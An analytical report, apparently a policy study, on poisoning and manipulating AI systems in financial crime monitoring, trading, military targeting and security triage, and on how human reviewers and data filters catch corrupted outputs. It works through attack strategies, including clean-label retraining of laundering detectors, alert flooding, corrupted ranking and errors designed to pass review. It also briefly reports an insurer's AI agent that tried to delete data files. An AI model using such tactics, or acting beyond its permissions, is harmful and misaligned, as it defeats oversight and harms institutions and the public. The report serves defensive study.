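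The Lancaster case began with a real magnitude 3.3 earthquake that caused no reported damage. A picture that seemed to show major damage to the city's Carlisle Bridge then spread on social media. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, delaying 32 services. Two weeks later, CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) noted that nobody had verified where the image came from and that the use of AI was still only suspected.

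I think Network Rail was right to stop the trains, even if staff thought the picture was probably fake, because delaying 32 trains does far less harm than running one over a broken bridge. In a ministerial answer in the House of Lords, Hendy (2025, *Railways*) says Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report and checks such reports against cameras, drivers' accounts and structural sensors while staff travel to the site. A camera pointed at the bridge might settle a case like this in minutes. After a serious earthquake, though, there could be fifty such pictures, some of them genuine, and too few inspectors to visit every bridge.

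### Do people ignore the next warning?

Officials often assume that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Fowlkes (2018), who led the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that Hawaii's "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts. This may well be true, but Fowlkes gave no measurement of it in the testimony.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence because so many American ones are false alarms, but the findings conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm rates. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Casualty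 counts are more reliable than people's reports of what they did, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

Neither study settles what would happen after an attack. A false tornado warning usually follows a real storm, so people may regard it as a near miss. They might be less forgiving of a warning about a missile or an earthquake that never existed. But a single failure in a system with a good record may do little lasting damage. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that the Nevada alert was the system's first "through and through" false alert.

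Some people may also switch alerts off after a false one. Americans can opt out of most emergency alerts on their phones, and those who do won't get the next genuine warning. Fowlkes expected better geographic targeting to reduce opting out, since people would get fewer irrelevant alerts.

If an adversary could cause enough false earthquake alarms, the operators might also require more stations to agree before warning anyone. People close to a real earthquake would then lose seconds they need to take cover. The USGS is adding safeguards against false triggers while trying to keep its alerts extremely fast.

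## What happens to financial monitoring when its AI is corrupted?

A bank that clears a suspicious payment may never learn whether it made a mistake, because money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from, seldom has a victim who complains to the bank. Banks therefore have little evidence of which decisions were right, and they increasingly give this job to AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of British financial firms used AI to detect fraud or planned to.

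Most banks follow a similar sequence. Software scores each payment or customer and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. An analyst looks at the account's history and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator also finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with a government financial intelligence unit. The bank can later use all these decisions as labels to retrain the scoring model.

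Sanctions screening compares the names of payers, recipients and company owners with official lists, and AI helps decide whether two spellings refer to the same person. Fraud detection often has to finish before the payment goes through. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent there proposes new fraud-detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect.

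Intelligence agencies can use suspicious activity reports to identify who is paying for weapons parts and which front companies belong to a sanctioned state, and to trace stolen money, such as the cryptocurrency taken from Binance in October 2026. If a corrupted model fails to flag a front company's payments, an agency may receive no reports about the company and conclude that it is dormant.

False reports could also mislead an agency. According to the Financial Stability Board, some institutions use generative AI to combine information from several sources and write up their investigations. If the software at three banks reads the same planted web page about a company, the agency may receive three reports that all repeat the same error from that page.

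### How a launderer could retrain the bank's model

When an analyst closes a case as harmless, the model may learn that similar payments are harmless too. Suppose a model's score for a pattern of payments is simply the share of past cases that reviewers judged illicit. The bank has $n_0$ old cases, of which a share $s_0$ were illicit, and adds $n$ new ones, of which reviewers judge a share $c$ illicit. The new score is

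$$s=\frac{n_0 s_0+n\,c}{n_0+n}$$

Suppose a model scores a pattern by the share of its cases labelled illicit, and raises an alert when the score is above 15%. The pattern starts with 40 cases, 30% of them illicit. If reviewers recognise only 10% of new cases as laundering, the score falls to 15% after 120 new cases and the alerts stop. If they recognise 20%, the score never falls below 20% and the alerts continue. The launderer can succeed only if the share of new cases that reviewers catch is below the alert threshold.

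Those 120 cases would be risky for the launderer, because reviewers would catch about 12 of them and any one of those might lead an investigator to the rest. A patient launderer could instead start with legal money that moves in the same pattern, and 40 cases would be enough. Reviewers would be right to close every case, so every label would be correct, as in the clean-label attacks on image classifiers. The launderer would move illicit money only after the model had learned from those cases.

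Once the pattern stops raising alerts, nobody reviews it, so no new labels correct the mistake. If the bank counts payments without alerts as legitimate when it retrains, the score falls further. The Financial Stability Board warns that biased outcomes can reinforce themselves by generating the data that shapes later decisions. A police investigation might expose the error, perhaps years later. Errors in fraud detection are easier to correct because customers notice missing money.

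A real model weighs many features at once, so a launderer couldn't calculate how many cases it would take to corrupt it. In the closest experiment, described in *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious examples in each round of retraining. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. This suggests that a bank watching only the error rate might get little warning before it rises sharply. However, the experiment used artificial, two-dimensional data, and a bank's model may not fail so abruptly.

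### Experiments on fraud detectors

There is little direct evidence on how poisoning affects AI that detects money laundering. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* argues mostly by analogy. For example, it describes an attack that disrupted software for grouping similar images and texts, and suggests that the same method could split or merge groups of suspicious accounts, but the experiment included no financial data.

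In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), Kure and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, to detect fraudulent insurance claims. After they swapped 5% of the labels between fraudulent and honest claims, the share of fraud the model caught fell from 88% to 47%.

The 5% figure understates how much the poisoning affected the fraud examples. If a tenth of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, swapping the labels of 250 fraudulent claims with those of 250 honest ones would change 5% of all labels but mislabel a quarter of the fraudulent claims in the training data. An attacker would need broad access to the insurer's records to do this, and the insurer would probably notice the extra losses. The experiment shows that fraud models are sensitive to wrong labels, but it is a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

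An outsider is more likely to get bad accounts into the data a bank assumes is clean. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested the effect of such contamination on a detector that learns what legitimate accounts look like and needs no fraud labels. The researchers mixed known fraud into the supposedly legitimate data and measured how often the detector caught "relational camouflage", in which fraudsters disguise their links to other accounts. The table shows the results on XBlock, a collection of blockchain data.

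| Fraud in the "legitimate" data | Camouflaged fraud caught | False positive rate | Overall score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 4.6% | 0.99 |
| 0.8% (the natural level) | 85.6% | 4.3% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 68.2% | 3.4% | 0.99 |

At 5%, the detector missed many more camouflaged fraudsters but still caught all the fraud of three other types. Its overall score stayed the same and its false alarms fell, so a manager who saw only those two measures might think it had improved.

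The effect was not consistent, though. On a second data set, from Reddit, the detector caught slightly more camouflaged fraud at 5% contamination than with clean data. Contaminating 5% of the data would also take many accounts, 50,000 in a set of a million. But the contamination consisted only of repeated fraud cases already in the data, and an attacker who designed accounts to mislead the model might need fewer.

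Launderers can also evade a model that nobody has corrupted. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tests attacks that redirect payments to different accounts without changing the amounts. Its main experiments allow only changes a criminal could realistically make, since a launderer cannot reroute whichever payments they choose. In tests without that limit, models trained to resist rerouting did worse than ordinary ones on two of four data sets when the attacker rerouted up to 2% of payments.

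A launderer is usually better off rerouting funds than poisoning the model, because rerouting works immediately and doesn't depend on when the bank retrains. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who expects to use the same channel for years, such as a state evading sanctions.

### Too many alerts to read

An adversary can also hide illicit payments by overwhelming the people who review them. Suppose a team can review 2,000 alerts a month and receives exactly that many, 800 of them truly illicit. A corrupted model then raises 10,000 alerts, with the same 800 among them. If the team picks alerts at random, it reaches about

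$$800\times\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000}=160$$

Banks usually rank alerts by risk, which helps a lot. The table is based on an assumed ranking that puts 70% of the illicit alerts in the top fifth, which is all the team has time to read. The last column covers one laundering network that accounts for 50 of the 800.

| | Alerts | Illicit alerts reviewed (of 800) | From one network (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
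| Normal month | 2,000 | 800 | 50 |
| Flood, random order | 10,000 | 160 | 10 |
| Flood, ranked by risk | 10,000 | 560 | 35 |
| Flood, ranking corrupted to put the network last | 10,000 | about 525 | 0 |

Corrupting the ranking hides the whole network, but the team finds only about 6% fewer illicit payments overall. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how an AI supplier's failure might spread through the banking system, notes that a worse ranking causes no immediate loss. Laundering goes undetected for longer, which may bring penalties later.

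A fivefold rise in alerts, from 2,000 to 10,000 a month, would be obvious, and the bank would have to respond quickly. If it could still review only 2,000 a month, after three months the backlog would be a year's work. The bank might raise the alert threshold until the model produces 2,000 alerts again, but it could then miss a launderer's payments that had scored just above the old threshold. It should therefore check the alerts that a higher threshold would remove before making the change.

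### Trading on false news

According to the Financial Stability Board, large exchanges use AI to look for market abuse, and trading firms use it to judge the tone of news and company announcements. A poisoned surveillance model could miss market manipulation, much as a poisoned laundering detector could miss money laundering. Software that trades on the news is also vulnerable to false stories, which can affect its decisions within seconds.

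On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The message went out at 1:07 p.m., and the main American share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, according to KQED. International Business Times puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, at 0.93%, or $136.5 billion on paper. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered. The recovery began about five minutes after the fall did, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*.

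Many analysts blamed the crash on high-speed trading programs that took signals from social media, but nobody knows the exact cause (University at Buffalo, 2015). The programs may have worked as intended, because news-reading software took a source's reputation into account and the Associated Press had a good one. Software also helped to correct the error. Dataminr, which scans tweets for its clients, warned them that the story might be false before the Associated Press announced the hack.

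A false story moved far more money on 7 April 2025, when reports spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) describes how the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain after the White House denied the story. The public broadcaster GBH (2025) reports that the market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m.

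People did much of the spreading. An X account with more than 850,000 followers posted the headline, commentators on the business channel CNBC discussed it, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. A reader, or a program that counted sources, could have treated these reports as growing confirmation. According to PolitiFact, the posts exaggerated an interview answer by one of Trump's economic advisers. Shares had started rising at 10:09, two minutes before the first post on X, so the posts can't have started the rally, though they probably prolonged it. It is unclear how much of the buying was automatic.

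Neither case involved a poisoned model, but both resemble retrieval poisoning because false text appeared where traders and their software look for news. Both errors lasted only minutes because somebody with authority could deny the story. Corrupted training data could do damage for longer. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes an experiment in which Gallagher and colleagues swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on 10% of a forecasting model's training examples, and trading losses rose by more than 130%. However, a firm that loses money that fast has good reason to switch the model off.

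### What supervisors have said

Financial supervisors now mention poisoning explicitly, though usually as one item in a long list of risks. In April 2025, the Bank of England named the manipulation of training data as a possible attack. It gave more attention to an accidental version of the problem, in which many firms use the same flawed model or data, misjudge the same risks and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. About half the firms in its survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

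Supervisors also lack data on attacks. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, reports that the Financial Stability Board suggested in October 2025 that authorities start collecting information on model poisoning and prompt injection. Until they do, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

Warnings about AI in finance grew stronger in 2026, but most concerned risks other than corrupted monitoring. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee judged that AI risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Bank also told Parliament that it was simulating "herding", in which many trading systems make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*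 (2026). In August, Financial Stability Board chair Andrew Bailey warned that advanced AI could change cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets, as Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports.

The Board's final guidance, from October 2026, recommends 12 voluntary practices, including accurate and secure training data, regular testing and human oversight. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights one of the guidance's case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. This is useful evidence about agents, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a financial model.

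### Would it look like a change in the economy?

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning financial AI is exceptionally dangerous because it "resembles a shift in economic conditions" rather than a hack. The memorandum gives no financial case or measurement to support this, and the claim fits some systems much better than others.

A lender whose credit-scoring model has been poisoned might notice a rise in defaults without being able to tell what caused it. Suppose the lender has 50,000 loans, of which 2%, or 1,000, normally default each year. The poisoned model approves bad borrowers, and defaults rise to 1,200. Chance alone would usually move the total by only about 30, so the lender would know that something had changed, but a mild recession could produce the same figure.

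The lender could then check whether competitors' defaults had also risen, which would suggest a recession rather than a fault in its own model. A faulty model would also concentrate the extra defaults among the kinds of borrower it had started to favour. These checks work only after the loans have gone bad, and they are weaker if many lenders bought the same poisoned model, because their losses would rise together. Investigators could still compare those lenders with ones that used a different model.

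The claim is much less convincing for money laundering. If a detector ignores one laundering network, the bank sees slightly fewer alerts, but prices and default rates don't visibly change, so there is no apparent economic change to explain.

Audits could expose this, depending on their method. The Financial Stability Board wants auditors and testers to be independent of the teams that build the models. But an independent auditor who tests a model against the bank's own closed cases will repeat the bank's mistakes, because the wrong verdicts are in the test data too. A better audit would have investigators re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the earlier verdict, although this would still miss a launderer who had so far moved only legal money.

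Fixed rules give some protection because they don't learn from past cases. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above a set amount, whatever a model concludes. But launderers know these rules and plan around them, which is one reason banks adopted models to look for less obvious patterns.

The best protection may be that laundered money often passes through several banks. If three banks each have a 30% chance of flagging a payment, and their models err independently, the chance that at least one flags it is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. Poisoning one bank's model so that it never flags the payment lowers this only to 51%. Much of this protection is lost if all three banks use a model from the same supplier, because a poisoned update could reduce the chance to zero. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* warns that a supplier's customers would find it difficult to spot a poisoned update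 that had passed the supplier's own checks.

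## Do human reviewers catch corrupted outputs?

Officials who defend military AI often say that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision support, quotes the post at the start.

That person can stop a corrupted output only if they have enough time to check it, evidence from outside the corrupted source, and the willingness to overrule the software. Cooper then promised that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the need for time to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that by the time a human authorises force, the software has already shaped the choice by ranking the targets and options.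 They make a policy argument without measurements, but experiments have tested parts of it.

### Twenty bad recommendations in a thousand

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are corrupted. If reviewers catch a share $c$ of the corrupted ones, $20(1-c)$ get through. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| Who reviews the recommendations | Share caught | Corrupted ones that get through |
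|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 20 |
| Reviewers who consult the same faulty database | 10% | 18 |
| Three rounds of such reviewers, all with the same blind spots | 10% | 18 |
| Reviewers with independent evidence | 80% | 4 |

An organisation in the second or third row can truthfully say that a person approved every recommendation. Even if review rounds missed errors independently of one another, it would need 16 rounds that each caught 10% of errors to match one round with independent evidence.

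Independent checks take a lot of staff time. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 checks would take 333 hours, or a day's work for 42 people. The Maven cell whose efficiency the US Army advertises has about half as many, at 20. A headquarters could check only the recommendations that would do the most harm if wrong, but it can't verify everything independently and still keep the full saving in staff.

Research on AI reviewers supports the same conclusion. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports tests of security agents in which a model that reviewed its own conclusion in the same context sometimes added new errors. A redesigned system reviewed each conclusion in a separate context and required stronger evidence before closing an alert, and the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The redesign changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to separate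 review alone.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

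People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge being overconfident about what AI can do, while those with more understand its limits. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

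These figures include switches to correct advice, so they measure reliance, not error. The group that knew most about AI was also small, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a smaller result that covers only harmful switches. When participants had started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, 32% of those with AI experience switched to the wrong answer, compared with 40% of those without. Experience with AI therefore helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough to be a reliable safeguard.

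*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

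This result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain it, though they can't prove that. But two conditions made the task easier for the reviewers. The cadets could compare the advice with the aircraft itself, which gave them independent evidence. They also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using a targeting system often sees the software's label first. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which the software raises no alarm and the person therefore does nothing.

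Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if it hasn't been compromised, but a backdoored model would also have passed its tests. The people best trained to respect test results might therefore trust it most.

### When the software says an email is harmless

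*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own product with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 real emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, while another saw an AI agent's verdict and a short reason for it. The researchers planted errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching a reason that fitted the email. For example, they gave a fraudulent message that imitated Microsoft 365 the justification from a genuine message.

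When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When it called a harmless email malicious, analysts wrongly agreed 54% of the time, while those without AI misjudged 48% of the same emails, a difference that could easily be chance. So analysts kept checking the agent's warnings but checked less carefully when it called an email harmless. This led them to miss malicious emails, the error an attacker would most like to cause.

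The analysts' trust was not foolish. The researchers had told them that 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct. Analysts without AI flagged 83% of the malicious emails in question and 35% of the harmless ones, so an analyst's own suspicion should multiply the odds that an email is malicious by about 2.4. Starting from a 5% chance, that gives odds of

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.83}{0.35}\approx 0.12$$

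or a probability of about 11%. The trial paid four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging an email was worthwhile only above 20%. An analyst who believed the 95% figure would have been right to accept the verdict despite some doubt. A targeted attack exploits this because the average stays accurate while the figure for the attacker's own emails is close to zero.

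Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. This makes sense for an uncompromised agent because it saves a great deal of time, but it removes the last check on a poisoned one. Of 20 malicious emails that the agent wrongly clears, about 3 would get past analysts working alone, 9 would get past analysts who see the agent's verdict, and all 20 would get through if nobody reviewed them.

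Other research suggests that experts resist automation bias better than these figures imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But Bono's participants were also professionals doing familiar work for performance pay, and they still showed the bias for one kind of error. Expertise may protect people mainly when they have a reason to look closely.

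Security staff seem aware of the risk of relying too much on language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked it above hallucination as a concern, but many were willing to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure.

There is less public evidence about intelligence analysts. The 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in open-source intelligence. The only directly relevant evidence it identifies comes from ten experts who could not tell fake threat reports from real ones, which is too small a sample for a reliable error rate.

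### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human even when they had seen the algorithm do better. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one explanation, which is that people expect software to be flawless and treat any error as proof that it doesn't work.

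Later studies found less consistent reactions, so a single visible failure won't make every team abandon its software. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, the response to an error may depend on the task, the user's expertise and whether the user can verify the output.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their total matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, the 45% includes some in which the participant's first answer was already right and didn't need to change.

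Military accidents show that people can die when operators trust a system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Patriot air-defence accidents of 2003, in which faulty automated identification and a habit of deferring to the system contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

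An adversary could try to provoke the second error by planting one obvious mistake. In the earlier example, 980 of the 1,000 recommendations are sound. If a publicised failure made reviewers reject an extra 10% of those, the agency would lose 98 good recommendations, nearly five times the number of corrupted ones. This gives some support to Hershkovitz's argument that suspicion alone can damage a force. However, the aversion experiments did not involve sabotage, and soldiers who suspect an enemy may react more strongly than forecasters who see a bad forecast.

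### Errors chosen to pass review

Ordinary malfunctions occur where the model is weak, and the results are sometimes absurd, such as a warship detected in a car park. Reviewers learn to recognise these failures. An adversary, however, can choose an error that resembles the system's normal output and place it where reviewers expect to find something, such as a false detection of a launcher at a known missile base.

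Suppose reviewers check 80% of the recommendations that surprise them against independent evidence, but only 10% of those that fit their expectations. If half of 20 accidental errors are surprising, reviewers will check nine of the 20 on average. If an adversary makes all 20 unsurprising, they will check only two on average, and at least 18 will get through. That is as many as when the reviewers had only the faulty database, even though better evidence was available. The percentages are invented, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list confirmation bias, the tendency to scrutinise information less when it fits existing beliefs, as a danger in these systems.

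A system's good record makes this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So if a backdoor leaves performance intact everywhere else, reviewers have months of good reasons to trust the system before it fails.

Attackers face difficulties too. A false record has to agree with any other evidence the reviewer might check, and an outsider may not know what that evidence is. Planted errors may also share a pattern, so catching one can lead investigators to the rest. Accidental errors can be just as plausible as planted ones, like the outdated entry behind the Minab strike. Most of the experiments above used random mistakes, so the claim that deliberately chosen ones are harder to catch is inferred rather than measured.

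### Reasons and references

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and developers often present this as a safeguard. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help people reject wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system that was right half the time.

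| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the high agreement with wrong answers would probably be lower on easier questions.

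Participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. They did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 did, but an attacker can edit out contradictions. The experiment's links led to real, mostly accurate pages. After retrieval poisoning, a link may lead to the planted document, where a reader who checks the source will find the falsehood confirmed.

Fluent answers can mislead even experts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

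Whether reviewers catch corrupted outputs may depend mostly on how much work a check takes. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an explanation took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A targeting system that shows a recent satellite picture beside the database entry would therefore probably help reviewers catch more errors than one that generates a paragraph justifying the entry.

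### Confidence figures and warnings

A stated confidence level helps reviewers only if it is accurate for the case they are reviewing. Bono's analysts had an accurate average figure and still missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared emails. A poisoned model may also assign high confidence to its planted errors, because it has learned them as thoroughly as everything else.

General warnings do little because they give people no way to pick out the bad advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice. This helped in one of four experiments and made no difference or slightly hurt in the other three.

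### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. *AI Watchdog* summarises research in which this and similar "forcing" methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in single decisions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's estimate. Only a minority changed their answers. Answering first may explain this, but the researchers had also told participants that the program was right only 68% of the time.

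Forcing methods don't always work. Three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 participants who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that best reduced overreliance in earlier work were often the ones users found most frustrating. A tired analyst may start entering a quick guess just to reach the AI's answer.

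The method also makes only the reviewer's judgement independent, since the reviewer and the software may still rely on the same evidence. If an analyst copies "naval facility" from a faulty database and the software used the same database, their agreement doesn't confirm the label. For a high-risk decision, the reviewer needs to judge first, using a source the software didn't use.

### Planting known errors

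People searching images find a smaller share of targets when targets appear in 2% of the images than when they appear in 50%, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. At the lower rate, they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is there. The corruption rate in the example of 1,000 recommendations is also 2%, so reviewers could become careless because nearly everything they see is sound.

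Airports deal with this by using software that projects a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, which also identify screeners who miss too many threats. The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examine whether similar tests directly improve the detection of rare targets, including ones that don't resemble the planted examples.

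An agency could do the same with AI recommendations. If it mixed 50 known errors into the 1,000 and reviewers caught 40, its estimated catch rate would be 80%, plus or minus roughly ten points. If they caught five, it would know that reviewers were missing most errors. Few other methods measure $c$ directly. The planted errors would also raise the share of bad recommendations from 2% to almost 7%, which might keep reviewers more alert.

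The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic threat images could make airport tests less effective. Similarly, a reviewer who catches every obvious error, such as a warship in a car park, may still miss a false launcher at a real missile base. The agency would need to plant plausible errors, preferably written by people who know what its reviewers expect. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw any approved errors before anyone acts on them.

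## Can poisoning be found, and can work go on when it is suspected?

A reviewer who rejects a wrong output removes one error, but the fault that produced it stays in the data or the model. To find the fault, defenders can check the data before training, inspect the finished model and watch how it behaves in use.

### Signing and tracing data

A digital signature lets a user confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes the file's hash, the fingerprint described earlier, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect later changes to the file. The NSA's 2025 guidance recommends signing trusted revisions of a dataset and keeping provenance records.

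Signatures prevent data from being substituted, but they can't show that the original data was correct. If a labeller marks a launcher as a truck, the wrong label will still pass the signature check as long as nobody alters it after signing.

Banerjee and Aarne want the same discipline applied to models. At least two people would have to approve a change to the training data or the release of a new model, and automatic checks would confirm that the model in service matches the approved one. Ideally, developers would also save the model's state at every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne accept that this would take too much storage.

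These records may be most useful after an attack. If an agency learns that one contractor's labels were false, it can look up which models used them instead of suspecting every model it owns.

### Screening before training

Filters score each training example for signs of tampering and remove the suspicious ones. Many look for odd text, which is a weak defence against planted prose like that described earlier. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers hid poison in training data advertised as improving a model's test scores. They then ran a filter that removed the most improbable texts and could discard up to 5% of the clean examples. The poisoned texts were, on average, less odd than the clean ones, and the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one set and none of those whose trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed phrase.

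A second filter removed examples that were still difficult for the partly trained model. It almost always ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones, so reversing the ranking would have separated the two nearly perfectly. But a defender doesn't know in advance whether to reverse the ranking, and an attacker who expects the reversal can adjust the poison.

Filters did little better against the contributors in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, whose poisoned examples looked like normal work. With most settings, the filters found none of them, and even with the best settings they missed more than half.

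The strongest results come from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for combined image and text data. It caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 test sets, while three rival filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. In its two worst cases, it also discarded 16% and 10% of the clean data. That could hurt a launcher detector, because a filter may flag pictures of a rare vehicle as unusual, and the detector needs those pictures most. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that some filters discard good examples even from sets with no poison, so flagged data is weak evidence of an attack.

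A filter that catches a share $c$ of the poison forces the attacker to submit $1/(1-c)$ times as much. To get 250 documents through, an attacker must submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even 250,000 documents are a tiny part of a leading model's training text. But the attacker also has to get the documents collected. In the comment-section attack described earlier, about 190,000 attempts yielded 250 documents, and adding a 90% filter would raise the number of attempts needed to 1.9 million. Screening can make a crude campaign much harder, but not impossible.

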